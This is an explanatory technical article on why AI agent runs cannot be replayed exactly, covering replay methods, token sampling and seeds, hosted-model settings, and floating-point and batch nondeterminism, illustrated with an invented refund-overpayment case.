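# Why AI agent runs cannot be faithfully replayed, and what re-running them can show

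## What an agent run is and what it means to replay one

A language model is a program that generates text in response to text. An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions as well as writing text. The model acts through tools, which are ordinary software functions it can call by name, such as a database search, a web browser or a payment service. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers and investigate faults. An agent run is one execution of a task, from the opening instruction to the final message.

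An agent given the same task twice often takes different steps. This makes failed runs hard to investigate, because engineers normally study a fault by reproducing it, and a second run may take another route and never reach the fault. Researchers and software companies have therefore built ways to "replay" agent runs. The word covers several procedures, which differ in how much of the original run they execute again and how much they load from a recording. These procedures support quite different conclusions about why the agent acted as it did.

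### The agent loop

The language model only turns text into text. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, builds the model's input, carries out its tool calls and stores the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) is a first-hand account of the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Many other agents follow the same pattern.

The harness first assembles an input, which in Codex contains general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a few facts about the surroundings (such as the agent's working folder), and the user's request. The model then generates its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The output contains either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call. If it contains a tool call, the harness parses it, extracting the tool's name and arguments (the values the tool should work with) from the text. The harness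 then runs the tool, appends the tool's response to the input, and sends the longer input to the model. The loop ends when the model writes a message without calling a tool.

Codex sends the whole history again with every request, so each input normally begins with an exact copy of the one before. The model works only from this input and what it learned in training. With a hosted model, however, storing every input Codex sends does not quite capture everything that could have influenced the agent, because OpenAI's server puts the pieces of the input in their final order and controls the content of one message. The server also returns part of the model's reasoning to the harness as an encrypted block, which the server can decrypt, along with a readable summary. Inputs can also vary when the task stays the same. Bolin mentions an early bug that made Codex list some tools in an inconsistent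 order.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write the loop in a compact notation:

Sᵣ → Yᵣ → Aᵣ → Oᵣ → Sᵣ₊₁

The state before round r, Sᵣ, consists of the user's goal, the conversation so far, any retrieved documents, the available tools, and the environment, which includes the clock and the contents of databases. The harness builds the model's input from this state, and the model generates the output Yᵣ. Parsing turns the output into an action, Aᵣ = Parse(Yᵣ). The tool's response is the observation Oᵣ, which depends on both the action and the environment at that moment, so the same call can return different results on different days. The harness then computes the updated state, Sᵣ₊₁ = Update(Sᵣ, Yᵣ, Aᵣ, Oᵣ). The state contains more than the model's input. For example, it includes a company's whole order database, while the model receives only the entries that a tool has fetched.

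### A refund of 900 dollars

One invented case serves as the example throughout. A customer buys ten chairs at 90 dollars each. One arrives broken, and the customer writes to the shop to ask for a refund. The shop's support agent has tools for looking up orders, opening pages of the shop's website, paying refunds and passing a case to a human.

In round 1 the model calls the order tool, and the observation is the order record, which lists ten chairs at 90 dollars each for a total of 900 dollars. In round 2 it opens the refund-policy page, which allows customers to claim back "the price of damaged goods". In round 3 the model outputs a call to the refund tool with the amount 900, and the payment service pays it, although the customer should have received 90 dollars. In round 4 the model writes a polite confirmation and the run ends.

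The model may have taken the order total for the price of a chair, applied the policy to the whole order, or written an extra zero, and each of these would produce the same tool call. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) includes a similar case among its six test incidents, in which an agent sets a refund amount to the order's identification number. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses another similar case, in which a support agent pays out because the customer's message contains a planted instruction. Shah warns against blaming the step that made the payment, since the agent has usually settled on the harmful action earlier. In the chair case, the investigator would have to consider whether the model had already settled on the wrong amount in text it wrote before round 3.

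### Four kinds of re-run

Any replay starts from a record, which is whatever the harness saved of the run's model inputs and outputs, tool calls, tool responses and settings. The harness runs again in all four procedures below, which differ in where the model outputs and tool responses come from.

| Kind of re-run | Model outputs | Tool responses | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playback | From the record | From the record | The harness receives the stored call for 900 dollars and processes it again |
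| Re-execution with recorded tool responses | Live | From the record | The model reads the stored order and policy page and generates a new answer |
| Live re-run | Live | Live | The agent looks up the order and the policy page as they are today |
| Counterfactual re-run | Live, at least after the change | Live or from the record, apart from any that the investigator alters | The policy page now reads "the price of the damaged item only", and everything else stays as it was |

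Published systems do not use these names consistently. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder for agent runs whose "mocked" replay takes both model outputs and tool results from storage, which makes it playback. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) uses "mock replay" for a live model with recorded tool outputs. NovaFabric's recorder also has an "exact" mode that runs nothing and only reports whether the record meets certain conditions for an exact repetition, among them a seed (a number that fixes the random choices) for every model call. Saying that an agent was "replayed" therefore means little without saying which parts were live.

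Many systems combine the procedures within one run. The tool in *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) serves stored results up to a chosen step, checking that each new request matches the recorded one, and then lets the run continue live. Chawla and Koul's system lets the developer pick any set of steps to run live and takes the rest from the record. For the chair order, an investigator could play back rounds 1 and 2 and have the model regenerate only round 3.

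Re-running the refund with live tools would pay the customer a second time unless the refund tool pointed to a test account. *DNative-Twin* (2026) lists three substitutes for a real tool: the recorded response, a read-only copy of the real system, and a stub, which is a small program that returns a prescribed result or failure.

### What counts as the same run

Anyone who claims that a re-run reproduced the original has to specify what was supposed to match. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes five levels of comparison: the final decision, the set of tools, the order of the calls, their arguments, and the results the tools returned.

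In the refund example, whether a re-run matches the original depends on what is compared. Suppose a re-run opens the policy page before it looks up the order and then refunds 900 dollars. It reaches the same decision with the same tools as the original but calls them in a different sequence. Suppose another re-run calls the same tools in the original sequence but refunds 90 dollars. It would look identical to the original if only tool names were compared, or if only decisions were compared and the harness logged them just as "refund", "refuse" or "escalate". The error is in one argument, so a record that omits arguments cannot distinguish the faulty run from a correct one. Comparing the results of the calls as well would reveal, for instance, that the shop had rewritten its policy page between the runs.

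Two runs that match at a detailed level also match at the coarser levels it contains. For example, runs that called the same tools in the same order also used the same set of tools. This guarantee does not extend to the final decision, and Khatchadourian found cases in which an agent called the same tools in the same order but reached different decisions. An agent can also repeat a decision while taking different steps. In *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), two commercial models repeated their decisions at rates of 94 to 95 percent, while the full sequence of calls, arguments and results matched at rates of 45 to 52 percent.

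Exact text matching is usually too strict a test for prose. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (Gupta, Bhatia and Li, 2026) found that repeated answers from an Adobe documentation agent varied in wording but stayed close in meaning. Tool calls need a stricter comparison, because a change such as a different account number usually matters. Some differences are still harmless. For example, the order of a call's fields often makes no difference to the tool.

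All such comparisons are between records, so a defect in the recording can go unnoticed. To test this in *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian deleted the same tool calls from the records of repeated runs. The agreement scores stayed perfect, even in a version where every call was deleted.

The more times an unchanged agent is run, the less likely it also is that all the runs agree. If an agent gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the chance that k independent runs all agree is 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ, which is 73 percent for three runs and about 43 percent for eight. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) separates two standards. Exact replay requires the continuation of a run to be bitwise identical, meaning equal in every stored digit. The weaker standard requires only that the possible outcomes occur with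 the same frequencies as before. If the support agent overpays once in ten attempts, a single re-run that refunds 90 dollars fails exact replay but is no evidence that the frequencies have changed.

### The output as event and as decision

Programmers have long debugged ordinary software by recording the inputs a program receives from outside and running it again on the recording, so that the program makes its own decisions a second time. Shah adapts this method to agents by treating the model call as "the one irreducible nondeterministic input" and storing its output. But that output is also the decision. The call for 900 dollars is unpredictable, so the recorder must save it to reproduce the run, but it is also what the investigator wants to explain. During playback the harness reads that call from storage, and nothing works out the amount again.

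Playback can still explain a fault in the harness. If the model had written "90.0" and the parser had dropped the decimal point, the parser would repeat the mistake during playback, where an engineer could watch it. In the example, the model itself wrote 900, so playback reproduces the overpayment but does not show why the model wrote that number. Nakajima (2026) states this limit explicitly in *The Log is the Agent*. Nakajima's system rebuilds a run exactly from its event log, but the guarantee covers only rereading an existing log, not running the agent.

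If the investigator runs the model live, the model makes a new decision instead of repeating the original one. If the new amount is 90 dollars, the investigator learns that the agent can get it right, but not what went wrong the first time. If it is 900 dollars, the error has recurred, and all three explanations are still possible.

Repeating the model's own computation exactly would be better than either, and it is sometimes possible. Hydari and Iqbal point out that five things together fully determine an output: the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), its input, the procedure for choosing tokens, the state of the random-number generator and the numerical environment. An investigator who controlled all five could reproduce the 900-dollar call, then examine and alter the original computation. But the repetition alone would not show whether the model had misread the order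 or the policy.

Even a fuller record may not show why an agent acted. Vispute and Kadam describe two runs of an agent that diagnoses database failures. In both, the agent makes an identical call to check a network component, in one run because it is working through the system layer by layer and in the other because it has noticed a code in an error message. The model may write down its reason, but it may have composed that reason afterwards. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore argue that a claim about what in a run's history caused an action should rest on an experiment that restores the state before the action, changes only the suspected cause, and lets the agent continue.

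Such an experiment requires the investigator to keep everything else still, or at least to know how much it moves. The harness is ordinary code, which its operator can preserve along with its settings. Beyond the harness, there are four sources of variation:

- the random choice of tokens
- arithmetic that depends on what else the server is processing
- models that change or disappear behind the same name
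- tools, websites and files whose contents have changed since the run

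## Random token choice and how one token changes a run

A language model generated the support agent's call for 900 dollars one token at a time. Before each token, the model scores every entry in its vocabulary, a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Software called the decoder then picks one entry, usually using a random number, and adds it to the text. The model then scores the whole vocabulary again, with the new token as part of its input.

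### From scores to a token

Hydari and Iqbal set out the calculation. The model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, h. Every token i in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length, wᵢ, and a constant, bᵢ, and these stay the same once training has ended. The token's score is

zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Researchers call these scores logits. Chance plays no part yet, because the same weights, input and arithmetic always give the same scores.

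The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum over all tokens makes the probabilities add up to one. The temperature, T, controls how strongly the decoder favours high scores.

Suppose the model has written the refund call as far as the amount, and only two tokens have a realistic chance: "90" with a score of 5.2 and "900" with a score of 3.0. (Real models may split a number into several tokens.) At a temperature of 1, exp(5.2) is about 181.3 and exp(3.0) about 20.1. The correct amount therefore has a probability of 181.3 / 201.4, or 90 percent, and the wrong one has 10 percent. Other temperatures give different odds from the same two scores:

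| Temperature | Probability of "90" | Probability of "900" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% |

Many decoders also discard unlikely tokens before they draw. Top-p truncation ranks the tokens from most to least probable, keeps the shortest list whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales those probabilities to add up to one. At a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95, both amounts stay in the draw, because "90" alone reaches only 0.90. At a top-p of 0.85, "90" is enough by itself, so the overpayment becomes impossible. Top-k truncation keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. Both rules remove improbable tokens whether they are right or wrong. If the model had misread the order and given "900" a probability of 0.90, a top-p of 0.85 would have made the overpayment certain.

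To make the draw, the decoder lays the remaining probabilities end to end between 0 and 1. Here "90" occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.90 and "900" the stretch from 0.90 to 1. A pseudo-random number generator supplies a number in that range, and the decoder picks the token whose stretch contains it. A draw of 0.37 refunds 90 dollars and a draw of 0.94 refunds 900. (In an equivalent procedure, the Gumbel form, the decoder adds a random amount to each token's temperature-scaled score and takes the highest total.)

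### What a seed fixes

A pseudo-random number generator is a deterministic algorithm that produces a stream of random-looking numbers. Its starting value, the seed, determines the whole stream. If an engineer restarts the generator with the same seed, the 0.94 comes up again at the same place.

The seed does not set the boundary between the two amounts. A newer version of the model might give "900" only 5 percent, which would move the boundary to 0.95, so the same draw of 0.94 would select "90". Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would also move the boundary, to about 0.99. A change in the input can also change which number in the random stream selects the amount. If a reworded customer message leads the model to write one extra token before the amount, the next number in the stream selects it instead.

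Small differences in arithmetic rarely change a given token, but the chance that they change at least one grows with the length of the output. Suppose they move the boundary between two tokens' ranges by 0.0001 at each step. Each random draw then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of landing between the old and new boundaries, which would select a different token. Over 10,000 tokens, the chance that this happens at least once is about 63 percent.

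When all of these things match, random sampling repeats exactly. Hydari and Iqbal prove this one token at a time for two copies of a model. If both copies have the same text and the same generator state, they compute the same probabilities, draw the same number and pick the same token. Their texts and generator states then still match, so the same argument applies to the next token. Hydari and Iqbal also supply a script that loads GPT-2, a small, early OpenAI model, twice on an ordinary processor and gives each copy its own generator with the same seed. Each copy samples from its 50 most probable tokens at every step, and the two produce identical text in matching software environments.

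### Which hosted models accept these settings

People who run a model on their own machines can choose the temperature and the seed. Customers of a hosted model can use only the settings the company offers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have withdrawn these settings for several leading models.

OpenAI (2023) presented its seed setting as a way to get "mostly deterministic" outputs. In its reference page *Create chat completion*, OpenAI now marks the setting as deprecated and promises only a "best effort" to sample deterministically, with no guarantee. The setting also belongs to Chat Completions, an older interface that many agents can no longer use. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra can call tools only through the newer Responses interface, and OpenAI applies the same rule to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter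 getting deprecated?*, a developer reported finding no way to set a seed in Responses.

Developers have also lost control of temperature in models that write out reasoning before they answer. OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from GPT-6 requests unless they switch reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow them to switch it off. *Using GPT-5.2*, an earlier OpenAI guide, already restricted these settings to requests without reasoning, and the first GPT-5 models return an error if a request includes them.

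Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and some values cause an error. The sampling settings it covers do not include a seed. The same restrictions apply to Claude Opus 5. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, dates the removal of temperature, top-p and top-k to Claude Opus 4.7 in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 evidently still accepts them, since Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) describe a side effect of changing them on that model.

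Google's position is less clear. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* includes sample code that sets Gemini 2.5 Flash's temperature to zero, but Google Cloud cautions that the available settings may vary by model.

| Model | Can the customer set the temperature? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2, Claude Opus 5 | No, and some values cause an error |
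| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes |

Cohere, a smaller AI company, makes a stronger promise to customers that consecutive requests with the same seed will produce the same tokens. It recommends setting a seed for debugging, but warns that updates to the model may invalidate it, so the seed may not help someone who investigates a run months later.

The loss of another setting may matter as much to investigators. Chat Completions can return the log probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. In the refund case, these would show, without any re-run, whether "900" had only a 10 percent chance of being picked or was by far the most likely token. OpenAI requires developers to drop this option too whenever a GPT-6 model reasons. Investigators then have only the token the decoder picked, and have to estimate the probabilities of the alternatives by running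 the model many times.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

The softmax formula is undefined at a temperature of zero because it would divide by zero. Programs that accept this setting usually take the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding. In the refund example, greedy decoding picks "90" every time and uses no random number. Even an exact tie is repeatable, because programs typically choose the tied token that comes first in the vocabulary.

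But Anthropic has warned that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at temperature zero. One reason is that the scores can shift slightly with whatever else the server is processing. The shift is far too small to change which token ranks first when the scores are 5.2 and 3.0, but it could if they were 4.1001 and 4.1000. Temperature zero also has no effect on anything outside the model, such as a policy page that someone has edited since the first run.

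Greedy decoding repeats mistakes as well as correct answers. If the model misreads the order and scores "900" highest, the agent will overpay on every run where the scores stay the same. Ten identical overpayments at temperature zero show an engineer that "900" had the highest score, but not how far ahead it was or how often the agent would overpay at the temperature the shop uses. Hydari and Iqbal recommend deterministic and seeded runs as diagnostic controls, for example to check whether a change in behaviour came from a new model version or a changed tool description. They caution that such runs do not show that the agent will behave deterministically in use.

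### From one token to a different run

In a chatbot's answer, a different token often changes only the phrasing. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, a model responds to the same short-story prompt several times without a seed. The stories share elements and some identical wording, but they differ more the longer they run, because the model computes each token from the text before it, including the tokens it has already generated.

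An agent has a second loop around this one, so a different token can also change which tool runs and what the model reads next. Hydari and Iqbal describe a support agent that writes a tool call either to look up an order or to escalate the case to a human. The two calls may begin with the same characters and first differ at a single token. In another of their examples, a data agent selects customers whose status is "active", but in a different run it selects those whose status is "active" or "pending". The queries differ by only a few characters, but the second can return many more customers.

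The refund run could have split in the same way before any amount came up. Suppose the shop's website also has a returns page that offers "the full price of the order" to customers who send everything back. In round 2 the model starts a call to open a page and gives the refund page a probability of 80 percent and the returns page 20 percent. Both are sensible places to look. In one run the draw selects the returns page, and the harness opens it and adds its text to the input for every later round. In round 3 the words "full price of the order" raise the score of "900", which may now be the most probable amount, and the payment service sends 900 dollars.

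This run diverged from a correct one in round 2, one round before the payment, when the agent chose which page to open. The choice was not a mistake in itself, and someone reading the record might overlook it. The random draw determined which page the agent opened, but the agent overpaid because the model applied a rule about returned orders to a broken chair. An engineer could correct that error even if the draw stayed random.

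Some differences between runs don't grow. If one run checks the policy first and another checks the order first, both reach round 3 with the same information. That information appears in a different sequence in each run's input, so the model's scores may differ a little from then on, but both runs may well refund 90 dollars.

A run involves so many choices that it is unlikely to repeat exactly, even when each choice is fairly stable. If a run contains 20 decisions, and each has a 0.95 probability of repeating given that all the earlier ones did, the chance that all 20 repeat is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. To raise that chance to 95 percent, each decision would need a probability of about 0.997. By the same arithmetic, if each of a thousand tokens has a 0.999 probability of repeating, all of them repeat only about 37 percent of the time.

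Reasoning models add many more random draws. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a reasoning trace is itself a sequence of generated tokens, so two traces may differ simply because the decoder drew a different token early on, rather than because the network chose at random between hidden lines of thought. Anthropic does not let developers switch reasoning off on Claude Fable 5.2, so two runs of an agent built on it can diverge in the reasoning before the agent calls a tool.

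These figures describe a typical run, but investigators usually study a run because something went wrong, and the failure may have depended on an improbable draw. Suppose 19 of the 20 decisions repeat with probability 0.95 and the other is the choice of "900", which has a probability of 0.1. A live re-run then reproduces the whole sequence less than 4 percent of the time. If an investigator restarts the agent just before it chooses the amount, it will refund 90 dollars nine times out of ten.

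### How often agents repeat themselves

Khatchadourian, a researcher at IBM, measured repetition in 2,957 recorded runs of financial agents. The agents worked on two sets of 50 invented cases with simulated tools. In the first set, they decided whether to escalate, dismiss or investigate suspicious transactions. In the second, they decided whether to repair, escalate or quarantine faulty data entries. Models on local machines ran each case eight times, and models from Google and Anthropic ran each case three times. A case counted as repeated only if all its runs agreed.

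The faulty-data cases produced the widest gap between decisions and the steps that led to them:

| Model | Trials per case | Temperature requested | Cases with the same decision every time | Cases with the same sequence of tools every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 0 | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 0 | 84% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 0 | 94% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | Company default | 84% | 26% |
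| Claude Opus 4 (25 cases) | 3 | Company default | 64% | 20% |

Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three trials on 42 of the 50 cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 13. The comparison covers tool names, not arguments.

One case involved a trade with a negative price. All three runs of Claude Sonnet 4 ended in "quarantine", but the agent also called the tool that passes a case to a human only in the first. In a real company, staff might therefore have heard about the problem in only one of the three runs.

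Some of the agreement on "quarantine" may come from the harness rather than the model. When the harness found no valid decision in a model's output, it filled in the last label on the task's list, which for faulty data was "quarantine". The records do not distinguish these defaults from the model's own decisions. Three unreadable answers would therefore have counted as perfect agreement, so the 84 percent may overstate how consistently the model decided.

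The logs for the Claude models recorded a temperature of zero, but the harness never sent that setting, so the models ran at Anthropic's default. The 26 percent is therefore not evidence about temperature zero. The harness did request a temperature of zero for GPT-OSS and Gemini, and it also sent GPT-OSS a fixed seed, yet both agents still varied. Gemini 2.0 Flash repeated its decision in only 68 percent of the suspicious-transaction cases. Khatchadourian did not isolate the cause, which could lie in the arithmetic, the model service or another part of the system.

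The rows are hard to compare because they use different numbers of trials, and unanimity falls as trials are added. If every case had two possible decisions, an agent that is unanimous on 84 percent of cases over three trials would be unanimous on between 63 and 79 percent over eight. The figure would be 63 percent if all cases were equally unstable, and 79 percent if a few could equally go either way and the rest never changed. GPT-OSS was unanimous on 84 percent of cases over eight trials, so its decisions were probably steadier than those of Claude Sonnet 4, which had the same score over three.

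The models are also several generations old, so the percentages should not be applied to current agents. Khatchadourian found the same gap between decisions and calls in *DFAH-Bench*, but the two papers share some of their records, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

Agreement and success also need separate measures, since an agent that gives the same wrong answer every time has perfect agreement. For repeated success, Khatchadourian points to a measure from τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that work with tools and users. If an agent solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and its chance of solving it every time is pᵏ. At p = 0.8, the agent has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 51 percent chance of succeeding in all three and a 17 percent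 chance of succeeding in all eight if it makes eight attempts. The chance of at least one success may matter to a company that lets engineers pick the best of several attempts, while a shop that pays refunds automatically needs to know the chance that every attempt succeeds.

Random variation affects ordinary benchmark scores too. If an agent has an 80 percent chance of passing each of 50 independent tasks, its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points. A five-point gap between two agents that each ran once is therefore weak evidence that one is better, and a five-point gain after an engineer changes an agent's instructions is weak evidence that the change helped.

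## Arithmetic that depends on what else the server is doing

Even at temperature zero, a hosted model can give different answers to the same input, partly because its scores change. A server that receives the same input twice may add the same numbers in a different order, and on a computer the order can change the total.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, illustrates this with a format that holds three decimal digits. In that format, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250, because the exact total of 1,253.4 has five digits and has to be rounded to three.

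Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format so coarse that the next number after 1 is 1.0078125. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the BF16 sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 depends on the order in which they are added.

(a + b) + c = 0.0043 + 1, which rounds to 1.0078125

a + (b + c) = 0.0016 + 1, which rounds to 1

The first line adds the two small numbers together before adding the 1, and their sum is just large enough to round the total up. The second line adds b to 1 first, and the result rounds back to 1. The same happens when it adds a. FP32, a 32-bit format, gives the same total in both orders here, but other sums still differ in FP32 by a much smaller amount.

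A token's score is a sum of many products, and the numbers in it come from earlier layers of similar sums. Even a short sum can give many different totals depending on the order in which its numbers are added. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers that should add up to zero, shuffled and summed them 10,000 times, and got 102 different totals.

### How the batch changes the order

Most language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips whose many cores calculate at the same time. While generating text, a GPU spends much of its time reading the model's weights from memory. One read can serve many requests, so servers process requests in groups called batches. Batch size changes as requests arrive and finish.

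The GPU runs a small program called a kernel for each operation, and how the kernel does the calculation often depends on the size of the batch. In a large batch, each core can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. In a small batch, that would leave cores idle, so the kernel divides a single request's sum among several cores and combines their partial totals. A sum of four numbers might change from ((x₁ + x₂) + x₃) + x₄ to (x₁ + x₂) + (x₃ + x₄). These are algebraically equal, but rounding may give them different results.

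Thinking Machines Lab traces the problem to three operations. Normalisation rescales a list of numbers by the average of their squares, and a kernel may split the calculation of that average among cores when the batch is small. Matrix multiplication, which applies the model's weights, can be split in the same way, and for small batches the kernel may also use different hardware instructions that add in a different order. Attention combines information from earlier tokens. With 1,000 earlier tokens, the kernel might process them in four groups of 250, then use a different number of groups when the load changes.

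If the support agent's request shares the GPU with three others at night and thirty at noon, only the grouping of its own additions changes. The other customers' text never enters the sum. A kernel is batch-invariant if it gives a request bitwise identical results regardless of which other requests the server processes with it, but most standard kernels lack this property.

### Thread timing or server load

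Engineers used to blame the timing of the cores. They thought the cores added their partial totals to a shared sum as they finished, in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab quotes several statements of this view, including one that also appears in the paper by Yuan and colleagues.

Some GPU programs work this way, but He points out that the kernels that generate text almost never do. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same result every time. Multiplying one row on its own gave a different result for that row than multiplying it in a batch of 2,048 rows, though each result was repeatable. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests should therefore produce the same outputs. A customer controls only one of those requests, so the results the customer sees still vary.

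*Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports an exception on Nvidia's GH200 chips, where a repeated computation matched the first bit for bit at only 30 percent of text positions. The cause was an attention kernel in cuDNN, an Nvidia software library, and switching that kernel off made the repetitions identical. An investigator should therefore check that a machine can repeat a computation under an unchanged load before attributing a difference to the load.

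### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Later differences brought the number of distinct answers to 80. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same.

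How long two runs stay identical before they diverge matters for agents. A refund call is only a few dozen tokens long, so it might well repeat even where a long answer would not. But a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before the call, which gives the runs far more chances to diverge.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 350 requests one at a time and then again at six requests per second. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but rarely realigned after it.

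The text of a response can change while its answer stays the same. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server, and 33 of 1,319 answers (2.5 percent) to school mathematics problems changed.

### How a rounding difference changes a token

At temperature zero, rounding changes the choice only if it reverses the order of the two leading scores, which are 2.2 apart in the refund example. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that moving three small models from one type of GPU to another typically shifted the gap between the two leading scores by 0.063 in BF16, which is far too little to turn the correct refund into an overpayment.

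Most tokens are as safe as this one, but about 1 percent of positions had a gap below 0.1. Among these close calls, the share of positions with a gap below some small value x is roughly ρx, where ρ lies between 0.06 and 0.17 depending on the model. A shift of size x changes the token about half the time that the gap is smaller than x, because a shift in the other direction only widens the lead. With ρ = 0.1 and x = 0.063, the chance of a change is

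½ × 0.1 × 0.063 ≈ 0.003 per token

and the chance of at least one change in 500 tokens is 1 − (1 − 0.003)⁵⁰⁰, or nearly 80 percent. The measured figures were of this order. Between 31 and 100 percent of test problems produced different text on at least two of the three GPU types, depending on the model and the benchmark. On a single GPU, where only the make-up of the batches varied, up to 25 percent of comparisons differed.

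The formula also shows why extra precision does not completely solve the problem. Cutting the rounding error by a factor of ten makes changed tokens ten times rarer, but some remain unless the error is exactly zero.

Above temperature zero, rounding also changes the probabilities the decoder samples from. Suppose it shifts the gap between the two leading tokens by 0.06. If they had been equally likely, one would now have a probability of 51.5 percent. In the refund example, "90" would fall from 90 percent to about 89.5, and a token at 99.75 percent would change by less than 0.02 percentage points.

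In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran questions through four models on four types of chip, repeating each test 50 times with other questions in the batch. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The underlying scores shifted by similar amounts throughout, so the difference came from the softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities. Results were similar across models and chips, although every test used BF16 and a single chip.

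Fu and colleagues suggest that the token probabilities from a single run might therefore be enough to estimate how easily rounding could change its text. If the harness saved those probabilities, an investigator could search the recorded run, without repeating it, for points where the top tokens were almost equally likely. OpenAI does not return the probabilities when a GPT-6 model reasons.

### The type and number of GPUs

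An investigator may also have to use different hardware from the original run. Yuan and colleagues tested four models in twelve set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. All the runs used greedy decoding, so the set-up would have made no difference if the arithmetic had been exact.

Accuracy varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024. Yuan and colleagues describe this variation as "up to 9%". That is the standard deviation across the twelve set-ups, so the best and worst scores must have been at least 17 percentage points apart. Answer length also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens per problem.

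| Number format | Standard deviation of accuracy | Standard deviation of answer length |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 (16 bits) | 9.15 points | 9,190 tokens |
| FP16 (16 bits, finer rounding) | 5.74 points | 5,990 tokens |
| FP32 (32 bits) | 0 | 0 |

These are the most extreme results in the study. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of only about one point, but its text differed between set-ups on over 90 percent of the problems. FP32 cut that to 2.2 percent but doubled both memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for the calculation. With LayerCast, the text differed on fewer than 3.4 percent of problems, and memory use was 34 percent lower than with full FP32.

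Yuan and colleagues found more variation in token probabilities with small batches, but Fu and colleagues found more with large ones. Their set-ups differed in several ways, including the number of GPUs, so the results don't support a general rule that a quiet server is more repeatable than a busy one.

Large models must be split across several GPUs, which then add their partial results together. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* reports that changing the number of GPUs can change the output even under greedy decoding, and that existing batch-invariant kernels did not solve this. An investigator who uses the same weights on two GPUs when the original server used four may get a different run.

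### Caches, split prompts and speculative decoding

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested three things besides batches that a server varies, using vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models. A server may read a long prompt in one piece or in several chunks. It may reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same text, which is called prefix caching. It also processes text differently when reading it from a prompt, many tokens at once, than when generating it one token at a time.

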